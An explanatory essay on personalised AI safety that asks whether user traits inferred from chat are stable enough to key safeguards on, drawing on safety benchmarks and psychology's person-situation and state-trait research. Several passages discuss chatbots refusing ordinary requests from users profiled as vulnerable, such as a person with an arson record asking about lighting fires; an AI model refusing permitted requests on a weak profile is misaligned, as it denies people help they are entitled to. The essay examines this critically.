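# How stable are the user traits that personalised AI safety systems try to infer?

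## What safety systems assume about the people who use them

Personalised AI safety means adapting an AI system's safeguards to who seems to be using it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. Developers mostly give these models the same rules for every user, such as not explaining how to build a bomb. A personalised system adds rules for particular users. It might withhold dosage information from someone in distress, or answer a teenager's question about dieting more cautiously than an adult's. These are trait-keyed safety decisions, which restrict, relax or change the system's behaviour because of an attribute it has inferred about the user.

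*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical chatbot answer to the question of how to get in shape for a big event: lose no more than a pound or two a week, cut portions slightly, and do cardio three or four times a week. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner with close friends. The paper's other user is 17, has few friends, lives with a depressed mother and has just finished treatment for anorexia. For that user, the same advice to eat less could help bring the illness back.

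The same medical advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of suggesting an over-the-counter painkiller for a headache, which is fine for most adults but may seriously harm someone who takes anticoagulants. Developers could write every answer for the most vulnerable reader, but then a runner who wants a training plan would get warnings about eating disorders instead, and so would many others. Knowing the user is appealing because it could help with the aim OpenAI states in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which is to catch the rare dangerous conversation "without overreacting in ordinary conversations".

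*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM scored the answers to their health questions twice, once in isolation and once alongside a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk when the profile was included. The increase was largest for fitness advice, where the share of high-risk conversations rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. These figures measure risk as judged by a model, not a clinician, and the study did not observe whether any user came to harm.

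### Four assumptions

For a chatbot to protect the 17-year-old next month using what it learned this month, four things have to be true.

1. *The attribute lasts.* Whatever made the user vulnerable when the system recorded it still holds when the system acts on it.
2. *The person's messages express it.* The user has typed something from which a careful reader could tell.
3. *The system scores it correctly.* It draws the right conclusion from those messages, and does not draw the same conclusion about people who merely write in a similar way.
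4. *The score predicts risk in the next conversation.* Knowing the attribute improves the system's guess about whether the coming answer could do damage.

These systems need all four assumptions to hold at once. If each held for four users in five, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two users in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a system shouldn't be judged by its most reliable assumption. The consequences also depend on which assumption fails. If the first fails, the system keeps treating someone who has recovered as if they were still ill. If the second fails, it doesn't recognise a vulnerable user who never mentions their illness. If the third fails, it restricts the wrong person. The fourth can fail even when the system knows the user well, because someone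 with a history of depression mostly asks about unrelated things, such as recipes and tax returns.

A safeguard does not always need every link, and one that reacts only to what the user has said in the current conversation hardly needs the first. In May 2026, OpenAI took a middle course with what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separate from long-term memory, and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Those tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they show much more about how the model responds to a warning sign than about how long the sign stays true.

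### Kinds of user attribute

A user attribute is anything a system may infer about a user. The first assumption is much more likely to hold for some attributes than for others.

Some of the traits that safety systems try to infer are fixed facts, such as a date of birth or a past operation. A system that gets one of these right can keep it. ChatGPT tries to infer a fact of this kind when it predicts whether a user is under 18. Income, occupation and level of expertise are also facts, but they change over the years.

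A trait is a characteristic on which people differ and which persists across situations and over months or years, such as impulsiveness or a taste for risk. A state is a person's condition on one occasion, such as being anxious tonight. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* treats personality states as having the same content as the matching traits but a shorter duration, which makes the two easy to confuse in a transcript. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* explains that two people with the same underlying tendency to be anxious can get different test scores because one of them had a bad morning. A clinician who wants to measure the trait has to separate it from the effect of that morning. A chatbot working from one conversation has the same problem, and usually has no second measurement to compare.

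Clinical conditions fall between the two. A diagnosis of depression or bipolar disorder may stay on a person's record for years while the symptoms come and go, and the danger can depend more on the symptoms than on the diagnosis. The teenager in the opening example has finished treatment for anorexia, so neither "has anorexia" nor "does not have anorexia" is a good entry for their profile.

Intentions differ from more general traits because they are tied to a particular purpose. Someone may want to hurt a particular man this week and nobody next week. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message may seem harmless by itself but more worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. Detecting an intention may therefore require some history, but that history does not necessarily reveal a lasting characteristic. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot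 behavior in mental health* (2026) varied a simulated user's clinical vulnerability and intent separately over 810 conversations. Worrying chatbot behaviour built up faster when the simulated user had mania or psychosis than when the user had depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, a difference that a single "vulnerable" label would have hidden.

Some recent systems do distinguish stable user traits from details that change during a conversation. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for teenagers that sits between the user and the chatbot. The system keeps a user profile and updates the emotional state and current topic in it at every turn. It treats age, school level, family environment, peer influence and personality as stable, and gives each a confidence score. It replaces a stable value only when a new inference has higher confidence.

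This rule can keep outdated information in the profile. Suppose the system stores "supportive family" in March with a confidence of 0.9. The parents separate in May, and in June the teenager drops a hint that the system reads as family conflict, with a confidence of 0.7. The system keeps the March value, although the June one is correct. The rule protects the profile against noise, which is sensible, but it assumes that what the profile describes doesn't change. That assumption is harmless for age but looks doubtful for family life in adolescence.

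*SafeCRS* (2026), a film and game recommender, by contrast uses the word "trait" for something it infers from one conversation. Its model must choose exactly one sensitivity from a fixed list, or "None" if the conversation suggests nothing. A parent who asks for a film without gore because the children are in the room might get the same label as a person who can never bear the sight of blood. The mistake is harmless for tonight's recommendation, but it would matter if the system reused the label the next evening.

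### Who supplies the profile

The case for personalised safety rests largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Most of these benchmarks give the system a completed user profile.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), by Yuchen Wu, Edward Sun and colleagues, introduced PENGUIN, the largest benchmark discussed here. The benchmark contains 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, each in a version with background about the user and a version without. Adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2% across six leading models. Wu, Sun and colleagues also found that some facts about a user help much more than others, so they built an agent called RAISE that works out which missing facts would help most and asks the user for them before answering. RAISE needs no extra training of the model. It improved safety scores by up to 31.6% over the unaided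 models and asked each user 2.7 questions on average.

A system can ask users about their traits instead of inferring them. This removes much of the third assumption, because users do the scoring themselves, and weakens the first, because the answer is fresh. It still relies on users to answer truthfully, and a 15-year-old who wants the answer an adult would get has an obvious reason to lie.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which pairs 157 user profiles, made up of medical conditions and criminal records, with 1,936 instructions. Of these instructions, 1,507 are requests that would be harmless from most people but that the benchmark counts as dangerous from the person in the profile. For example, someone with an eating disorder might ask how long a person can go without food. The model sees the profile and the request together, and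 its safety score is the share of dangerous requests it refuses.

The first version covered 18 models, all of them now old, which refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. The models refused requests about physical health least often, at 10.3%. When In and colleagues had 15 of the models list what the particular user should not be told before answering, the average for those models rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 83.5%. The version published in November 2025 extends the test to 20 models, and In and colleagues draw the same conclusion from it. So a model may have a correct profile of the user and still fail to use it, and better inference would not fix that.

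The benchmark also takes the fourth assumption for granted. In one example, a person with a record of arson asks for the quickest way to start a fire, and the expected response is a refusal. But people with such records presumably also need to light campfires, and the design doesn't distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. To check that models stay helpful, In and colleagues reused the dangerous requests with the profile of a healthy adult with no criminal record. A model that refused every request from people with a medical condition or a conviction would therefore lose no points.

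Kempermann and colleagues gave user profiles only to the model that judged the answers. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 factors. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money, and another model rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, with and without the client's profile. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without the profile, but those to highly vulnerable clients fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile was included, for all three models and in both subjects. Answers to low-vulnerability clients scored slightly higher with the profile than without it.

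Their second experiment tests the assumption about messages more directly. The researchers asked regular chatbot users which of the 14 factors they would be most likely to mention when seeking advice, then added one, three or five of these to the question. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. Choosing the factors that professionals thought most relevant did no better, because the two lists were nearly the same. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of the top five factors. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the judge against human experts, and that people may not actually disclose what they say they would.

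The 14 factors include age, income, debt, education, family situation, social network and state of health. None is a personality trait or a mood. The two-point drop therefore supports a claim about circumstances, and a developer who cited it to justify inferring neuroticism or risk appetite from chat would be going beyond the evidence.

In and colleagues acknowledge that U-SafeBench assumes the user's profile is already known, and they leave inferring it from chat history to future work. Wu and colleagues attempted this with PSG-Agent, which extracts a profile from a user's past chats and sets its safeguards accordingly. The extraction was right 89% of the time for health and psychological conditions, 73% for a group containing profession, economic status, education and locale, 68% for age, gender and marital status, and 61% for personality and emotional state. Conditions that users state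 outright are easier to extract. GPT-4o did no better when it was simply given the past chats, judging 61.7% of cases correctly with them and 61.9% from the request alone.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o wrote each chat history to reflect an existing profile, deliberately including clues to it. The experiment therefore tests the third assumption in a setting where its design guarantees that the second is true.

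Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used real chat histories, but only 5,657 of their 15,555 health conversations (36%) came after an earlier conversation that had revealed something durable about the user's health or circumstances. In the other 64%, a safeguard that reads user profiles would have had nothing to read. The researchers refined the extraction step by inspecting its output, but they had no medical records or questionnaires to check the profiles against. Their study therefore shows what a profile drawn from real chats would change, but not whether the profiles were accurate.

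| Work | Source of the profile | Who sees it | Tests inference of the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENGUIN | Part of the scenario | The model | No; RAISE asks the user |
| In and colleagues | Written for the benchmark | The model | No |
| Kempermann and colleagues | Invented by professionals | The judge; in the second experiment, the model sees parts | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Ten starting profiles, with mood and topic updated in use | The safety layer | Not for the stable attributes |
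| Wu and colleagues | Extracted from synthetic chats | The safety layer | Yes, against the profile behind each chat |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Extracted from real chats | The judge | Extracts it, without an outside check |

### Terms for measuring the assumptions

Psychologists and engineers have a common stock of numbers for testing claims like these four.

A *correlation* measures how closely two scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a thousand people take a risk-taking test in January and again in June. If the correlation is 0.8 and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 80 in every 100 people who were above average in January will be above average in June. If the correlation is 0.3, about 60 in 100 will be, and guessing would be right for 50.

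*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a group's scores that is not random measurement error. A bathroom scale that gives one person readings of 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute has a lot of random error. If error makes up 30% of the variation, reliability is 0.70.

*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. If a program rates risk-taking by counting swear words, its scores are reliable because the same text always gets the same rating, but they may measure only vocabulary, in which case they are not valid.

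The other four terms describe yes-or-no decisions, and an imaginary service with 1,000 users, 50 of them minors, can illustrate them all. The *base rate*, the share of all users who have the attribute (here, being a minor), is 5%. The system flags 40 of the 50 minors, so its *sensitivity*, the share of users with the attribute whom it flags, is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 adults, so its *false positive rate*, the share of users without the attribute whom it flags, is 10%. Of the 135 flagged users, 40 are minors, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged users who have the attribute, is about 30%.

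Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". For the decision whether to refuse a request, Wu and colleagues report a recall of 0.616 and a precision of 0.939. PSG-Agent therefore refused about six in ten of the requests it should have refused, and about 94% of its refusals were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 79.7%, these figures imply that its false positive rate was about 4% and that about 48% of the benchmark's requests call for refusal, a share the benchmark's designers chose. PPV falls as an attribute becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, so it would be lower for an attribute such as having just left treatment for anorexia, which applies to far fewer than half of any chatbot's users.

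## How well behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another

Suppose a chatbot notes from a conversation about investments that a user takes risks, and consults the note when the same user asks about combining medicines. It is relying on cross-situational consistency, the degree to which people keep the same rank relative to one another on a behaviour when the situation changes. Consistency can be high even when people behave differently in different situations. Almost everyone talks less in a seminar than at a party, but talkativeness is still consistent if the most talkative guests are also the most talkative students.

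Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over how consistently people behave across situations. In the person-situation debate, one side held that lasting traits account for much of what people do, while the other held that the immediate situation matters more. Both sides came to accept much the same measurements but disagreed about how to interpret them.

### Low correlations between situations

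In a study published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren the chance to cheat on a test and also looked at their honesty in other situations, such as when they could steal money. According to Macmillan's *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, a textbook chapter, a child's behaviour in the cheating test was almost useless for predicting honesty in a different situation.

A year later, Theodore Newcomb reported on 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations, with questions such as "How much of the time did he talk at table?" Mischel recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that only 54 or 55 of every 100 boys who were more outgoing than average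 in one situation would also be more outgoing than average in another, compared with 50 by chance. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which did much to start the debate, reviewed four decades of such work. The correlations he found between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, according to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). Psychologists often quote 0.3 as the upper limit. Many readers took the book as an attack on the idea of personality. Mischel later said his claim was narrower. He argued that researchers had looked for the wrong kind of consistency because they assumed that people must keep the same rank on a trait, relative to each other, in every situation.

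### What averaging buys

In a 1979 reply subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time", Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour. Someone may snap at a colleague because of a headache or a missed train, but the effects of such chance events cancel out over many days. Diener and Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), credit Epstein with showing that, for several kinds of response, reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions.

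A person's score on any occasion can be modelled as their long-run average plus a departure from it that is unrelated to the departures on other occasions. If *r* is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between people's long-run averages, scores on two single occasions correlate at *r*, because the long-run average is all they have in common.

Take *r* = 0.2, and set the total variation at 1. Differences between people contribute 0.2 and the departures contribute 0.8. Averaging *k* occasions leaves the 0.2 alone and divides the 0.8 by *k*, so with 20 occasions the departures contribute only 0.04. The averages now vary by 0.24 in total, of which 0.20, or 83%, reflects lasting differences between people. The general rule, which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula, is

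reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 between situations is low, but an average over all 21 situations would have a reliability of about 0.77. That is high enough to say with some confidence which boys were more outgoing on the whole, so the low correlation doesn't show that the boys were all alike.

But a safety system usually has to act on the next conversation, where the user's behaviour will again depart from their average, and averaging past conversations does not reduce that departure. The correlation between an average of *k* past occasions and one new occasion is the square root of the product of *r* and the average's reliability. For 20 occasions and *r* = 0.2, that is √(0.83 × 0.2), or about 0.41. Even with an unlimited history, where the reliability reaches 1, the correlation cannot exceed √*r*, or about 0.45.

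The table gives the results for *r* = 0.2. Its last column again assumes bell-curve scores.

| Past occasions averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the next occasion | Of 100 people above average so far, number above average next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 64 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65 |

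Observing someone on 20 occasions instead of one doubles the correlation with their behaviour on the next occasion, but observing another 80 adds only 0.03. A chatbot with years of a user's history may therefore estimate that user's average behaviour very well and still predict poorly what the user will do tomorrow.

This also makes it easy to test a profile in a misleading way. A developer might split each user's 40 conversations into two halves, score risk-taking in each half and compare the scores. With *r* = 0.2, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.83, which looks excellent. But the system would use the profile to make decisions about single conversations, where the correlation between the profile and the user's behaviour is about half that.

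The limit of √*r* applies only to predictions made from a person's long-run average. Real conversations also break the assumption that departures from that average are unrelated, since someone worried about a biopsy on Monday is probably still worried on Tuesday. Yesterday's conversation may then be a better guide than the average of the past year. A safeguard that also reads the user's new message has some direct evidence about the new departure, which past conversations cannot provide, so it is not bound by the limit on a stored profile alone.

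### Stable patterns of variation

In his reply, Epstein treated changes in behaviour from one situation to the next as noise. Mischel thought that some of this noise might be a pattern. In a study published in 1982, he and Philip Peake repeatedly observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota over a semester and recorded how conscientious each one was in settings such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Other undergraduates had chosen the behaviours and settings, so that the researchers wouldn't impose their own idea of conscientiousness.

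The students' rank changed a great deal from one kind of situation to another, as it had for Newcomb's boys, but their behaviour within one kind of situation was stable over time. For example, a student might consistently arrive early for class but return library books late. This is evidence against the view that inconsistency across situations is only measurement error, because such error would also have made behaviour appear inconsistent when the same situation was observed repeatedly.

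The Carleton study also tested Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen's 1974 proposal that people who consider themselves consistent on a trait are consistent, and that averaging them with everyone else hides this. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, reanalysed the data and found that these students did repeat their own pattern of being more conscientious in some situations than in others. The average correlation between one measurement of the pattern and another was near 0.5, but it was negligible for students who considered themselves inconsistent. So when a user tells a chatbot "I'm a careful person", the statement may be true of the situations they have in mind but of little use for predicting their behaviour in others.

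Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns directly in a study of children aged 7 to 13, published in 1994. They worked at a residential summer camp that treated behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Before choosing which situations to record, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other children at the camp and noted the conditions that people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. From these the researchers picked five situations:

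- another child teases, provokes or threatens the child;
- another child makes a friendly approach;
- an adult praises the child;
- an adult warns the child;
- an adult punishes the child with a "time out" from the group's activity.

Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The researchers scored each child's behaviour against the norm for each situation, which removed effects shared by nearly everyone, such as getting angrier when teased than when praised. This left each child's own profile across the five situations. The researchers drew up this profile twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions. If departures from a child's average were only noise, these correlations would average zero.

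The correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, after friendly approaches and not especially so after warnings. Mischel and Shoda call these "if… then…" patterns, because *if* an adult warns Child 9, *then* the child is likely to have an outburst.

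When the researchers made the test harder by comparing only the three unpleasant situations, the patterns held up for only some behaviours. The correlation was still 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, but it fell to 0.08 for whining, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the higher correlations are moderate, and they come from children with behaviour problems over a single summer. They show that part of the variation is systematic, but not that an observer could predict a particular outburst or that the patterns would last until the next summer.

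The idea is attractive for personalised safety because an average can hide the differences that matter. A user who takes risks with savings but is careful with medicines could have the same overall risk score as a user who does the reverse, yet a warning about drug interactions would be much more useful to the second user. Mischel and Shoda compare averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but that isn't enough to predict whether it will rain on a particular day.

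Learning such a pattern takes much more data than learning an average, because the system needs several observations of the same person in each kind of situation. It also has to divide situations in a way that matters to the person. The camp researchers deliberately avoided outward categories such as "woodworking" or "dining hall", since a child might be both teased and praised in either. Conversation topics such as "finance" and "health" seem to be outward categories too. A user's behaviour may depend more on whether a friend has just criticised them or whether they are hiding the question from a spouse, and a topic label would capture neither.

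### Traits as distributions of states

William Fleeson proposed another reconciliation, which doesn't require a list of situations. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states. On this view, an extravert spends more time than other people at the outgoing end of the scale but still has many quiet hours.

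Fleeson tested this with experience sampling, in which people report what they are doing and feeling several times a day during their daily lives. In three studies lasting two to three weeks, participants rated how well words for the Big Five traits described their current behaviour. These traits, which most personality research now uses, are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and intellect (or openness).

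In Fleeson's study, the typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait. People varied more from one report to the next than their averages differed from one another. Their behaviour varied as much as their emotions did, although most people think of emotions as temporary and of traits such as extraversion as lasting. But each person's average for one week closely predicted their average for another, with correlations typically around 0.9, among the highest in psychology.

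The Spearman–Brown formula shows that these findings are consistent. If single reports correlate with each other at only 0.2, the average of five reports a day for a week has a reliability of 0.90. Fleeson concluded that the situation side of the debate had been right about behaviour at a given moment, and the person side about average behaviour.

How much a person varies is also fairly stable. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated between 0.93 and 0.96 from one week to the next. The size of their fluctuations was less stable, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.82. A system could in principle learn how well each user's average predicts their behaviour in the next conversation.

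How much any of this matters depends on the value of *r* in everyday life, which larger and newer studies let us estimate. They usually report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the proportion of variation in repeated scores that comes from differences between people rather than variation within each person. Under the simple model above, the ICC equals *r*.

*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* (Lindner, Stieger and colleagues, 2023) analysed reports that 962 German-speaking adults made on their phones four times a day for six days. Differences between people accounted for 16% to 26% of the variation in their Big Five states, depending on the trait. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of all 24 reports from one person would have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.89. However, that average would correlate with a single new report at no more than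 about 0.5 for the most consistent trait and 0.4 for the least consistent.

Other samples give higher values. The naturalistic part of *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* found ICCs from 0.48 for extraversion to 0.58 for agreeableness. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports ICCs of 0.54 to 0.67 for what people experienced, but 0.31 to 0.55 for what they did. *Momentary PERMA*, which collected nearly 11,000 wellbeing reports from 160 people, found ICCs from 0.20 to 0.62 and gives 0.20 to 0.50 as the normal range for measures of passing states.

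| Study | What people reported | Share of variation between people (*r*) | Highest possible correlation between a person's average and one new report (√*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Big Five states | 0.16–0.26 | 0.40–0.51 |
| *Construal and Contact* | Big Five states | 0.48–0.58 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Older adults | Trait-related behaviours | 0.31–0.55 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Older adults | Trait-related experiences | 0.54–0.67 | 0.73–0.82 |
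| *Momentary PERMA* | Wellbeing | 0.20–0.62 | 0.45–0.79 |

The figures vary too widely to apply any single one to chatbot users. A more varied group of people raises *r* because the differences between them are larger. Questions that cover a whole day also raise it, because each answer is already a kind of average. Lindner and colleagues excluded people with mental health disorders, who are among the users that safety systems are most meant to recognise, and this may have lowered their figures. Among older adults, the values were lower for behaviour than for experience. Typing a message is a behaviour, so the values for chatbot messages may be lower too.

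Measurement error also lowers *r*. A careless tap on a phone, for example, counts as variation within the person even though the person hasn't changed. *What Predicts Within-Variance After Correcting for Measurement Error?* (2025) reanalyses an earlier review of such studies with a correction for unreliable measures. If 30% of all the variation were error, correcting for it would raise a raw *r* of 0.20 to 0.29, and the highest possible correlation with a person's real state on the next occasion from 0.45 to 0.53. Latent state-trait models properly separate error from both the lasting trait and the passing state.

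An average from one week of reports may reflect an unusually bad week. Shryock, Condon and Weston studied this problem in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect* by comparing people's average emotions over a week and over a year and examining how many reports each comparison needs. The Spearman–Brown formula cannot be used to calculate that number, because it assumes that the long-run average does not change.

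All of these studies rely on what people say about themselves, which is a different kind of evidence from chat messages. Researchers have begun to study how consistent people's writing is across situations by comparing what the same people write in different Reddit communities.

### The value of a modest correlation

Trait theorists have a good answer to the criticism that their correlations are small. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, presents traits as descriptions of how people behave over long periods, which a single act neither confirms nor refutes. Many of the outcomes people care about also develop over long periods. Fleeson lists happiness, distress, career success, marital satisfaction and length of life among the outcomes that traits predict about as well as anything does. For example, a small tendency to be irritable can affect a marriage because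 its effects add up over thousands of evenings.

A low correlation between a trait and behaviour does not show that the situation matters more. If a trait accounts for a tenth of the variation in some behaviour, the other nine tenths include measurement error and the effects of everything nobody measured. To attribute the remainder to situations, researchers have to identify those situations and show that they predict the behaviour better than the trait does.

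There is some evidence that traits also predict behaviour at single moments. *How Stable, Really?* summarises a later analysis by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who compared ordinary personality questionnaires with repeated reports of behaviour across a number of studies. Questionnaire scores predicted people's average behaviour, as expected, but they also predicted behaviour at randomly chosen moments well. Fleeson had been less positive in 2004, when he wrote that traits do not predict momentary behaviour very strongly. The limit of √*r* applies to questionnaires as well as chat histories, so even these predictions can't be close to certain.

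Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 can still help someone decide where to direct limited attention. Suppose again that *r* is 0.2, and that a service wants to predict which users' next conversations will fall in the riskiest tenth. If it picks 100 users at random, about 10 will have such a conversation next. This rises to about 17 if it picks users whose last conversation was in the riskiest tenth, and to about 27 if it picks those with the riskiest averages over 20 conversations. That improvement would help a crisis service decide whom to call first. But if a system refused to answer the users with the riskiest averages, it would misjudge most of them, because about 73 in 100 would have a next conversation outside the riskiest tenth.

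A profile is therefore more useful for decisions that cover many conversations. An average over 20 past conversations correlates at 0.83 with the average over the next 20, provided the person doesn't change. A profile could therefore support a mild adjustment whose benefits build up over months, such as suggesting breaks to someone who habitually chats through the night. It gives much weaker support for refusing a particular request, such as the one in U-SafeBench from a person with an arson record who wants to light a fire.

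## Separating lasting traits from passing states and measurement error

Suppose a system scores a user's anxiety at 80 out of 100 on Monday and at 40 on Friday. The user may have been much calmer on Friday, or may have felt the same on both days while the system misread one of the conversations. A developer needs to know which, because better scoring would correct a misreading but would not remove a difference caused by a real change in the user's mood.

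An intraclass correlation counts both passing states and measurement error as variation within the person. Latent state-trait (LST) theory, a family of statistical models developed by Rolf Steyer and his colleagues, separates the two. *States and traits in psychological assessment* (Steyer, Ferring and Schmitt, 1992) applied the theory to psychological testing, and *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (Steyer, Schmitt and Eid, 1999) extended it to personality research.

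### Three parts of a score

LST theory starts from an older idea, that any score is a true value plus measurement error. It then allows the true value to differ from one occasion to the next:

score = trait + occasion effect + error.

The trait is the person's lasting level. The occasion effect is how far the person really is from that level at the time, because of the situation and their own reaction to it. The error is whatever the measurement got wrong. Occasion effects and errors average zero, and the model treats all three parts as unrelated to one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. That gives three ratios:

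trait share = trait variance / total variance

occasion share = occasion variance / total variance

reliability = trait share + occasion share.

LST papers call the trait share the consistency coefficient and the occasion share occasion specificity.

Suppose a measure has a total variance of 1, with 0.45 from the trait, 0.25 from the occasion effect and 0.30 from error. The trait and occasion effect together give it a reliability of 0.70. Scores from two occasions have only the trait in common, so they correlate at 0.45. If all three components follow a bell curve, then of every 100 people who score above average, about 82 really are above average at that moment, about 73 are above average on the trait, and about 65 will score above average next time.

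So a fairly precise measure can be a poor guide to the trait. Even if all the error were removed, the correlation between occasions would rise only to 0.45 / 0.70, or 0.64, because the occasion effect would remain. A low correlation between occasions also doesn't prove that a measure is bad. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis*, a paper on screening for obsessive-compulsive disorder, points out that a measure of something strongly tied to the situation can be perfectly reliable without a high correlation between test and retest. If a developer reports only that an anxiety score has a reliability of 0.70, readers therefore can't tell whether the system can use the score next month.

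The occasion share can still include predictable behaviour, because LST theory counts a person's particular reaction to a situation as part of the occasion effect. The child at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp who was unusually aggressive after warnings from adults reacted this way repeatedly, but an LST model without data on the warnings would treat each outburst as a passing state.

### What the model needs

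Researchers cannot observe the three parts directly, so they infer them from how scores vary together. This requires at least two occasions and, on each, at least two indicators, which are separate scores for the same attribute. *The stable component of maternal depressive symptoms*, a nine-year study that measured mothers three times, got its indicators by splitting the items of a depression scale into two halves that were as similar as possible.

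We can call the halves A and B and assume that each has the variances in the example above. The calculation uses covariance, which measures how far two scores vary together. Here it equals their correlation because each score's total variance is 1.

| Comparison | What the two scores share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A with itself on the same day | Trait, occasion effect and error | 1.00 |
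| A with B on the same day | Trait and occasion effect | 0.70 |
| A on one day with B on another | Trait | 0.45 |

The last row gives the trait variance, 0.45. The difference between the last two rows gives the occasion variance, 0.25, and the difference between the first two gives the error variance, 0.30.

*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* used essentially this arithmetic because its sample was too small for the usual software. The indicators were the first and last seven trials of a task in which children had to hold back a response. According to the work it cites, the method gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as ten people. Unbiased estimates are right on average over many studies, but the estimate from a single study of ten people could still be far from the true value.

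The subtraction works only if the occasion affects A and B equally. Geiser, Bishop and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, show that researchers can drop this condition if they have a third indicator on each occasion. The halves also have to measure the same trait, and often they don't quite. People tend to answer a given question in the same way each time, partly for reasons peculiar to that question. *Longitudinal relation between state-trait maternal irritability and harsh parenting* found that a model with one common trait fitted mothers' answers about irritability poorly, while a model with a separate trait for each of the four indicators fitted well when those traits were allowed to correlate. The last row of the table compares A with B because comparing A with itself on another day would count the peculiarities of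 A's questions as part of the trait.

### What an ICC leaves out

With only one score per occasion, a researcher cannot calculate the middle row of the table. The researcher knows that the total variance is 1.00 and that the trait contributes 0.45, but cannot divide the remaining 0.55 between passing states and error.

Geiser (2020), in *Single‑Factor Longitudinal Models for Single‑Indicator Data*, works through a model in which each score is a trait plus error. If real occasion effects exist, the model counts them as error and makes the measure look less reliable than it is. In Geiser's example, the estimated reliability would be 0.45 instead of 0.70. The model may still fit the data well, so a good fit doesn't rule out this mistake.

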